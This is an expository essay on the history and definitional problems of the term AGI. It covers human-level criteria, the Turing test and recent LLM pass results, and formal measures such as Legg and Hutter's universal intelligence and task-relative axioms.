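# Why the term AGI resists a scientific definition

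## Where the term AGI came from and what a scientific definition would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad rather than task-specific intelligence, usually one that matches human beings. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, have made it their goal. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at economically valuable work. Some governments refer to AGI in their AI strategies, and forecasters predict when it will arrive. But AI researchers disagree about what the term means and even whether it has a coherent meaning, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024).

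Most proposed definitions of AGI are human-level criteria, which set the threshold by comparing a machine's performance with that of humans. They differ over which kinds of performance count and which humans the machine should be compared with. Some of that disagreement goes back to the first people who used the term.

### The name and its first users

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying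 an aircraft or planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud also thought that real AI systems would probably develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence.

Few people noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase. The term in use today came out of an email exchange around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book on ambitious approaches to machine intelligence with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he found this title too provocative, since software for narrow tasks is also real AI, and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel objected to the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because its opposite, "weak AI", was insulting to the people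 who built existing systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The participants remember the exchange differently. In an interview that AI Podcast Clips published as *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, Goertzel was no longer sure whether the suggestion came from Legg or from Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. Voss told Camille Morhardt on an Intel podcast that the three of them settled on the term together.

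There is less doubt about the purpose of the name. In the Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell said that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed too far in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Voss complained that the intelligence belonged to Deep Blue's engineers. The program played superb chess but could not play draughts. He and his colleagues wanted to return to the original aim of AI, a machine that thinks and learns as people do.

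Voss's idea of AGI already differed from Gubrud's. Gubrud defined it by the work a machine can take over, and Voss by a machine's ability to learn almost any skill a human can learn. A system built with the skills for every existing job could meet Gubrud's definition but not Voss's if it could learn nothing further. Voss applied this reasoning to large language models (programs trained on vast quantities of text), telling Morhardt that they are not AGI, however much information they hold, because the core model doesn't change when it is given new information.

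The name also served a purpose that had little to do with measurement. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators for his own projects. He and Bruce Klein, a futurist who had been trying to raise funds for the work, organised a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and an annual conference followed from 2008. At the workshop, Goertzel found that many researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject for fear of damaging their reputations. He kept the conferences neutral between technical approaches and deliberately separated the goal from the means of reaching it. This made the community easy to join and let people work under the same name without agreeing on how they would recognise success.

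Goertzel himself was never fond of the term. He pointed out that no real system is completely general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics. (Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and later wrote a formula for it.) Goertzel nevertheless thought the term had served a "sociological function".

Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time and now teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided the field into people whose work supposedly mattered, because they openly sought a machine that could do everything humans do, and everyone else, whose limited aims looked frivolous by comparison. Bryson added that many of those limited aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped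 to advance machine intelligence. If she is right, "general" drew part of its meaning from a contrast with other people's research, which can't be used to test a machine.

The meaning of AGI has also shifted. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Handling physical objects remained what machines did worst, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks. They came to cover only cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

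### General intelligence in psychology

The phrase "general intelligence" was a century old when Legg and Voss borrowed it, and it appealed to them partly because it recalled an established quantity, the g factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Spearman explained this by proposing that every test draws on one common factor, g, and on an ability specific to that test.

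In the simplest version of the model, a person's score on a test equals the test's loading multiplied by the person's g, plus a part specific to that test. The loading measures how strongly the test depends on g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, if a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test has a loading of 0.7, the predicted correlation between them is 0.56. Researchers work backwards from a table of observed correlations to find the loadings that would reproduce it.

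So g describes how people differ from one another. The scores of a single person or machine contain no correlations. Researchers could give the same tests to many machines and extract a common factor from the results, but it might not be the same factor found in people.

Psychologists also disagree about what g is. It could be a real feature of the mind or brain that causes the correlations. In the mutualism model, separate abilities strengthen each other as they develop, which produces the correlations without any common cause. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) explains that g would then be an index, a weighted sum of scores. Searching for its seat in the genes or the brain would be pointless, and choosing between indices would depend mainly on how well each predicts. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, went further, telling Scientific American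 that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. She argued that different problems need different abilities and that some abilities conflict, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor long-term planners.

The title of the 2014 paper takes up a remark the psychologist Edwin Boring made in 1923, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring meant this as a narrow starting point, to serve until observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though readers often take it for a joke or a confession. He compared intelligence with power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. Just as power can be observed only through some machine, he wrote, intelligence can be observed only through some special ability, so no test measures it in a pure state. He also acknowledged that test scores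 leave things out, since the US Army had competent surgeons who scored low.

Boring refused to count the mazes and puzzle boxes that experimenters used on animals as tests of intelligence until someone had shown that performance in them correlates with the common factor. The same caution applies to computers, because a test validated on one kind of subject has to be validated again on another.

### Four requirements, and the case of temperature

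A scientific definition of AGI would need a property that exists apart from the test, a procedure that measures it, agreement between different measures, and a reason for placing the threshold where it is. Temperature is a useful comparison because it meets the first three requirements, though that took a long time, and doctors set a threshold on it to define fever.

A hot stone warms the water around it whether or not anyone measures its temperature. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann found no such independence in intelligence tests. He argued that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers or bricks, but that a test score looks like the same sort of measurement only because it is a number. Intelligence is what psychologists call a construct, a property that no one observes directly and that researchers infer from tests. A construct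 can be real, but someone has to show that a single property lies behind the scores, and the dispute over g is about whether one does.

*How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, opens by asking what had to stay fixed before anyone could turn "how hot" into a number. A mercury thermometer needs fixed points, such as melting ice for 0 and boiling water for 100, and rules for reading the column between them. These make possible an operational definition, which states the procedure for checking whether a term applies. For example, a bath is at 40 degrees if the mercury settles at the 40 mark. The physicist Percy Bridgman at first held that such operations are the whole meaning of a concept, but he later stopped claiming to have a complete theory of meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

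His early view runs into trouble when there is more than one kind of thermometer. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the subject, gives readings for three liquids. All three agree at 0 and 100, where the maker has set the marks, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water reads 26. If each instrument defined its own concept, there would be three temperatures and no disagreement. Anyone who thinks there is one temperature has to say which instrument is right, without a trusted thermometer to check them against.

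Physicists got out of this circle slowly. In early work on very high temperatures, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured heat by the shrinkage of clay. On Chang's account, the rival methods were as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and according to the NYU notes, their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Thermodynamics later supplied a temperature scale that does not depend on any particular substance, which let physicists determine how inaccurate each liquid thermometer was. Tests of machine intelligence often disagree too. A system may do brilliantly on one and badly on another, and without a comparable theory no one can tell which result is wrong.

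Temperature does not fully meet the fourth requirement. Many doctors count a temperature of about 38 °C or higher as a fever because healthy people seldom run that hot and infections often push them there, but nothing special happens in the body between 37.9 and 38.0. A clinic that wanted to miss fewer infections could sensibly choose a lower figure. The boiling point of water is a different kind of threshold because the water itself changes at that point.

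The threshold for a fever is thus partly a convention, but this does little harm because two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has a fever can still agree on the temperature. People who disagree about whether a machine is AGI have no such shared measurement unless the first three requirements are met. Setting the threshold at human level also needs a justification. Gubrud had a practical one, that armies and factories change once machines can replace the people in them. This justifies a threshold for replacing people, but it would not settle whether a machine is intelligent in Voss's sense.

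### The vocabulary of testing

Most attempts to test for AGI rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might have 100 algebra problems, each worth one point. If the five best systems all score between 97 and 99, the benchmark is saturated, meaning the scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish systems that may still differ greatly in ability.

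A claim that a system does algebra at human level also needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. Suppose that first-year university students average 62 points and mathematics teachers average 94. A system that scores 80 would be above human level if the tester recruited the students, and below it if the tester recruited the teachers. The system's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that determines what it can see, remember and do during the test. With a calculator and a place to keep notes, the same model might score 95.

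Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. If the 100 problems and their solutions have been on the internet for years, a high score may reflect memory more than skill at algebra. Mitchell, speaking to Scientific American, raised this objection to using the SAT (a US college admissions test) and the bar exam for lawyers as AI benchmarks. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, and examiners rely on that connection, but it may not hold for a machine with the same score. Boring made the same point about the maze, and it applies to every human-level criterion that borrows a test designed for people.

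The disagreement over definitions matters outside research because the term is now used there too. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who took part in the AGI conferences from early on, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions in circulation, and the choice between them may decide which systems a law covers. Any proposed definition therefore raises a political question as well as technical ones. The questions to ask of each are what it measures, whom it compares machines against, who decides whether a machine has met it, and, where machines have already met it, what happened next.

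## The Turing test and intelligence as a judgement made by the observer

The Turing test is the best-known human-level criterion for machine intelligence. A judge holds typed conversations with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to decide which is the person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, almost half a century before Gubrud wrote about artificial general intelligence. At least one widely followed forecasting question about AGI still includes a version of it. Researchers reported in 2025 that a language model had passed the test, but this persuaded few people that AGI had arrived.

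### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, to find out which is which. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't recognize them by voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for instance by claiming to have a woman's haircut, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

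The human baseline is therefore how often the man deceives the interrogator. If interrogators went wrong in 30 games out of 100 when a man was playing, a machine would match him by causing about 30 wrong decisions. Turing did not set a number himself. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent figure in his paper belongs to a separate prediction. Turing believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

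Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Answering that question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which Turing thought absurd. The game also relies on people's opinions, but an interrogator's verdict can be right or wrong, unlike a reply to a pollster. Because the game gives a procedure for checking whether a machine has succeeded, many readers have taken it as an operational definition of thinking.

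Typed questions also kept a machine's appearance from influencing the interrogator and allowed questions on almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, the respondent waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would have revealed that the respondent was a machine.

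Turing called one objection to his test "a very strong one". A machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed to pass for a person, just as a man pretending to be a machine would fail because of his slow arithmetic. Turing replied that nobody need worry about this objection if a machine did manage to play the game well. He treated success as enough to show thinking, but did not claim that every thinking machine would succeed.

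### Turing's "emotional concept"

Two years earlier, in the report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. He added that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. This is the earliest form of the argument that machine intelligence is a psychological category, which depends partly on the people who apply it.

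According to *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), the same report contains the first, restricted version of the test. One person plays chess against two others, one of whom chooses moves by following written rules with pencil and paper, doing by hand what a computer would do. Turing had tried something like it and thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell the opponents apart.

Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014) explains that he meant what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose application depends partly on how observers react. Colour is a common example. On this view, whether a tomato is red depends on how it looks to people as well as on its physical properties. Proudfoot argues that this is why Turing's game depends on whether the interrogator is fooled.

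Even if intelligence is a judgement made by the observer, some judgements are better than others. Someone who sees a tomato as grey under a yellow street lamp is wrong about its colour, because the standard is how it looks to normal observers in normal conditions. Turing's normal observer was an average interrogator who was not an expert on machines. Proudfoot points out that, for Turing, the judgement also depended on the object's own properties.

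The comparison with colour has a weakness, because a person who learns how a chess program works may stop calling it intelligent, while studying optics doesn't stop anyone from seeing tomatoes as red. Turing made this point in 1952, when he said that if one could see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one would regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking. So two people can judge the same machine differently because one of them knows how it works, and the average person's verdict can change as knowledge spreads. A test that relies on observers' judgements therefore has to specify who the observers are and when they make their judgements.

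### The 2025 test and its successors

In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with participants in the United States. Each interrogator held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would mistake the program for the person half the time.

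Jones and Bergen told some of the models to adopt a humanlike persona. With that prompt, interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%, a rate not significantly different from chance. They chose the two baselines far less often, picking OpenAI's older GPT-4o in 21% of games and ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist, in 23%.

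The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a peer-reviewed version in May 2026. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones said that with the right prompts the models showed "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". The models passed only when the researchers gave them an elaborate prompt.

The 73% figure is also an odd measure of indistinguishability, because interrogators who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would have chosen it as the human about half the time. The interrogators evidently noticed some difference and took it for a sign of humanity. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of games. LLaMa's 56% is closer to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Turing asked only how often the interrogator goes wrong, so by his standard GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMa.

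In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finnish, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They registered this prediction in advance and then ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Each game had at least three rounds, in which a judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, and chose between them. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

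The final verdicts were right in 17 games and wrong in 16, and in the other three the judges were too unsure for their verdicts to count. Segersven and Henttonen scored this by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, which gives 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification. Their prediction had failed, and the model passed by the rule they had set in advance. That rule was generous for so small a study, because it required only that the score not differ significantly from chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and a score of 0.36 would mean the judges were right about two times in three. The researchers had also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which they accept may have helped it.

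Other versions of the game have given less clear results. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model and then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% when talking to a model. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions in which everyone was both a judge and a suspect, and participants still sometimes took models for people. Segersven and Henttonen note that Temtsin and colleagues reached a different result in 2025 with another version of the test.

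### Why passing changed few minds

GPT-4o could write computer programs and answer questions on almost any school subject, but it did no better in Jones and Bergen's test than a program from 1966. The score was clearly measuring something other than general ability. The Finnish experiment suggests what that was. The researchers had the model write its own prompt so that their skill would not affect the result. The model's instructions were to seem like an ordinary person, not to seem intelligent or helpful, to forget details, to express uncertainty and to avoid understanding everything too quickly. A model that follows such instructions passes partly by hiding what it can do, like Turing's respondent who gave the wrong sum.

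The result also depends on the judges. In 23 rounds of the Finnish games, judges took colloquial language as a sign that a person wrote the answer. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in the rest, mostly because the model had written the colloquial answer. Judges who based their decision on language of any kind were wrong more often than right. Those who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, did somewhat better than chance. If the judges had known how well current models imitate casual Finnish, the same model might have failed.

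People can also fail the Turing test. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on the test, each of the two human participants was mistaken for a machine by at least one judge.

Sociologists had used the imitation game for two decades to study human groups, by asking members of one group to pass as members of another. In one such study, Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Nobody would conclude from this that they were less intelligent. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the game as a test of whether someone can appear to belong to a particular social world, which they think takes real competence. In an earlier experiment with rock climbers, a model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

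Philosophers have an older objection, that passing the test shows only surface mimicry. A machine could in principle store a reply to every possible conversation in a table and look up the right one. The table would be far too large to build in practice, but the example shows that a conversation alone isn't enough to determine how a machine produced its replies. Passing the test is therefore not enough for anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its answers.

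### The AI effect

Another explanation for the muted response is that people lower their opinion of any task once a machine can do it, a tendency called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized it in a well-known maxim, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Pamela McCorduck, author of the AI history *Machines Who Think*, observed that once a machine solves a problem, people no longer count the problem as evidence of intelligence.

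McCorduck also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Speech recognition, for example, became ordinary engineering as it became reliable. People can stop calling a technology AI without changing their minds about intelligence. Her observation about evidence of intelligence matters more for AGI, because it bears on whether any test could keep its authority after a machine had passed it.

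In the 1940s people regarded chess as a model of intellectual activity, which is why Turing used it in the first version of his test. Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2025) describes how chess lost its importance in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Between 2015 and 2017, the program AlphaGo defeated the world's best players of Go, a more complex game. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, Béchard writes, it "barely made the news". A friend of his thought that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman.

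The friend may well be right about 1995, but on Turing's account, people who had never seen such a machine would be reacting partly to its unfamiliarity, so their reaction would not show that their judgement was better than ours.

### Human pride or easier tasks

Some people explain the AI effect by a wish to protect human uniqueness. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that when machines acquire an ability, we reclassify it as merely mechanical to preserve the distinction between ourselves and them. Proudfoot recounts that Turing likewise thought many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they did not like it, and that they would feel humbled as a species if it came true. People have reportedly raised the standard for intelligence in a similar way for animals, whose abilities no engineer has programmed.

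The alternative is that people learn something from each success. Before Deep Blue, the only good chess players were humans, who could also do many other things, so it was reasonable to assume that strong chess required broad intelligence. Deep Blue played strong chess without broad intelligence. People who then stopped using chess as a test of general intelligence were correcting their mistaken assumption about what chess requires.

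For chess, the evidence favours this second explanation. Voss was unimpressed by Deep Blue, but he hoped to build a thinking machine himself, so he can hardly have been defending human uniqueness, although he did have a rival approach to promote. Turing moved from chess in 1948 to unrestricted conversation in 1950, long before any machine could beat a strong player, so he had no defeat to explain away.

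Success in conversation is harder to dismiss than success at a single game, because a model that passes the Turing test can usually write code and answer exam questions as well. But the objections to treating a pass as a sign of intelligence are much older than 2025. Wolfe Mays, who worked at the same university as Turing, criticised the test soon after it appeared, and the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block did so around 1980. Critics who had accepted the test until a machine passed it would be better evidence that people reject the result out of wounded pride.

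An experiment could better distinguish these explanations. Researchers could show people the same work, such as the solution to an unfamiliar puzzle, and tell some that it came from a person, some an animal and some a machine. They could also vary what people learn about the solver's other abilities and whether they learn how it reached the solution. If people are correcting a mistake about the task, they should rate the solver higher when they learn that it also does well at other tasks and lower when they learn that it does not. If they are protecting human uniqueness, they should rate the machine lower than the person even when they believe both have the same range of abilities. If Turing was right in 1948, learning how the solver reached the solution should lower people's ratings whatever else they know.

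The Finnish games give some evidence of what people count as intelligence, because the judges gave a reason for each verdict. But the researchers asked them who was human, and a judge can recognise a machine because it seems too clever. So their reasons show what people expect of a machine more directly than what they count as intelligence.

The psychological argument is strongest against definitions that rest on the word "intelligent", because an observer's knowledge and expectations can change the answer while the machine stays the same. It has less force against Gubrud's definition, which is based on the work a machine can take over. People may disagree about how much of a job a machine must do to count, and companies have an interest in where that line is drawn, but whether a machine can run a mine does not depend on how intelligent it seems to observers.

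## Definitions that leave humans out: universal intelligence and adaptability

The result of a Turing test depends on who is judging. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence without mentioning people, so that a machine's score would not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The best-known attempt is a formula published in 2007 by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, whom Goertzel credits with the name AGI. Other researchers define intelligence by how well a system adapts to problems that nobody prepared it for. Both approaches still require someone to decide which problems count and how much each one matters.

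### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ scores would not work because they only compare people with other people. Legg and Hutter looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common and summarized it as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

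An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, and an environment is whatever the agent interacts with. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the agent's action, the fallen coins are its observation and the money is its reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter used rewards to set the goal because a dog or a simple machine can't follow spoken instructions, but a tester can reward it for winning a game or solving a puzzle.

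They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reward is multiplied by the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of program length. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum (Σ) of these weighted rewards over every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate.

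Program length captures the ordinary idea of a pattern. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Simple environments get more weight partly because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights, however small, would add up to infinity. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the correct answer, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that using Occam's razor is part of being intelligent. Their weights are meant to reward agents,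 on average, for using it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions made in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The number sequence is also odd evidence for a definition meant to leave humans out, because people wrote the tests and decided that 10 was the right answer.

The formula ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and the program is useless in the others. A crude learning program, which keeps a table of which actions led to rewards, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to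 the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter did not know how high humans would score on their scale. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses, and they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Human level therefore has no special place on the scale. The formula also has no threshold, so anyone using it to declare a machine AGI would have to choose a number and defend it.

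### A definition without an exact test

Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly. Finding K for an environment requires finding a program that describes it and ruling out every shorter program. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which are which.

Legg and Hutter accept this. They distinguish a definition of intelligence from a test for it, and draw a comparison with randomness. Statisticians test whether a sequence of digits is random by checking it for a long list of regularities, but a sequence could pass every test and still follow some hidden pattern. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the ideal definition and improve the tests.

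They suggested an approximate test that would generate programs at random, treat each as an environment, and weight the agent's results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, described the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations can approach the true score, but nobody can say how close they have come.

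Another option is to replace K with a measure of complexity that is computable because it includes a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does this for puzzles like those in IQ tests. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (the next letter is m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (the next letter is g) has a complexity of 12. People have taken the C-Test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable, but they criticise the test because it only requires answering questions, not acting in an environment that responds.

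### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem would remain even if someone could calculate K. A program's length depends on its programming language, and a task that takes one line in one language may take ten in another. The definition of K must therefore specify a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs and so determines how long each description is.

Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, the shortest description of the first is 2 bits long and that of the second is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent X gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the second, and agent Y does the opposite. X therefore scores 1/4 and Y scores 1/32, which makes X eight times as intelligent as Y by this measure. On another reference machine the lengths are swapped, and Y is eight times as intelligent as X,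 although neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians' standard answer to such worries is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translator, so the length of the shortest program for a given output differs between the two machines by at most a fixed number of bits. That difference is negligible when compressing a very long file. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is in the exponent, so a difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of eight, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10^30.

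Some comparisons don't depend on the machine. An agent Z that succeeded in both environments would score 9/32 on either machine and beat both X and Y. More generally, if one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it ranks higher whichever machine sets the weights. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the order of other agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

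Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". By changing the reference machine, they could push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and the score of any computable policy, however foolish, arbitrarily close to the maximum.

In a simplified version of their construction, the reference machine's shortest program describes an environment with two buttons. The agent receives rewards as long as it keeps pressing the left button, but if it ever presses the right one, it gets nothing from then on. Because this environment has the shortest description, it carries much of the total weight. An agent that can only press the left button therefore gets a high score, while a curious agent that tries the right button once gets a low one.

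The choice of reference machine does much less harm when a system only makes predictions, because each new observation corrects the system and a bad machine causes only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that wrongly expects disaster from pressing a button will never press it, and so will never learn that it was wrong.

A defender of the formula can reply that these machines are contrived and that a natural one would give sensible results. Leike and Hutter call one of their own examples unnatural. But nobody has found an agreed way to say which machine is natural. One could require the machine to be easy to translate into some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone must then choose the standard machine.

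Legg and Hutter's measure describes a property that exists apart from any particular test, but it gives different scores depending on the reference machine. No theory determines which score is right, whereas physicists could use the thermodynamic temperature scale to judge between thermometers.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Many arguments against general intelligence rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has the same weight. A related result applies to learning.

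The result for learning is easy to check on a small scale. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the last one. There are 16 possible strings. A program that always repeats the third digit is right for 8 of them, and one that always chooses the opposite digit is right for the other 8. Every rule gets exactly 8 right, because each of the 8 possible beginnings has two possible endings and the rule correctly predicts one of them.

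Giving all 16 strings the same weight means assuming that the past provides no information about the future. If 0000 and 1111 are more common than 0001 and 1110, and the other strings are equally common, the program that repeats the third digit does better. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it gives simpler environments more weight. They are right, but the choice of reference machine determines which environments count as simple.

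So the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that can learn medicine, plumbing and chess. These subjects are full of regularities, and a learner built to exploit them will do better than one that isn't. But the theorem does imply that no learner is better than the others regardless of the problems it faces. Anyone who calls a system general therefore has to say which problems they mean and how much each one counts.

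### AGI relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) builds a definition around this requirement. An agent is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of encountering each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. It must also satisfy nine axioms.

The breadth axiom requires the agent to reach a set score on nearly all the tasks it meets, for example at least 0.7 on 95% of them. The agent must also become competent at a new task after limited practice, and experience with some tasks must improve its performance on others. If it can do two tasks separately, it must be able to combine them without needing vastly more resources. Small changes to a task, such as rewording the instructions, must not lower its score much. The remaining axioms require it to pursue high-level goals without reprogramming,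 do better with tools than without them, judge accurately how likely it is to succeed, and keep within constraints such as safety rules.

Under these axioms, an agent that got full marks on every task without practice or tools would not count as AGI, even though each axiom sounds reasonable on its own. Two of the axioms require that experience and tools each raise the agent's average score by a set amount, and this agent's score could not go any higher.

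Majumdar's first result is that the same agent can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another. The proof compares a distribution containing only one task, which the agent does well, with another containing only a task it does badly. This shows that the choice of tasks can matter, but a single task is a poor test of breadth. The result also follows almost directly from the definition, which already refers to a distribution of tasks.

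In a result on fragility, Majumdar also claims that if an agent fails any task, an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop it from being AGI. But his theorem requires a change larger than the share of failures the breadth axiom allows. If the axiom allows 5% failures and the agent passes every original task, replacing 3% of the tasks with ones it always fails would still leave it within the limit. A small change can disqualify only an agent that was already close to the limit. His proof that no agent can be robust to every kind of change has a similar flaw, because it works only if the axiom allows no failures.

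Majumdar also claims to have ruled out unlimited transfer from familiar tasks to new ones. But his theorem limits how far an agent's average score on its practice tasks can differ, in expectation, from its true average over all tasks. This limits the measurement error but doesn't restrict how much the agent can learn from practice.

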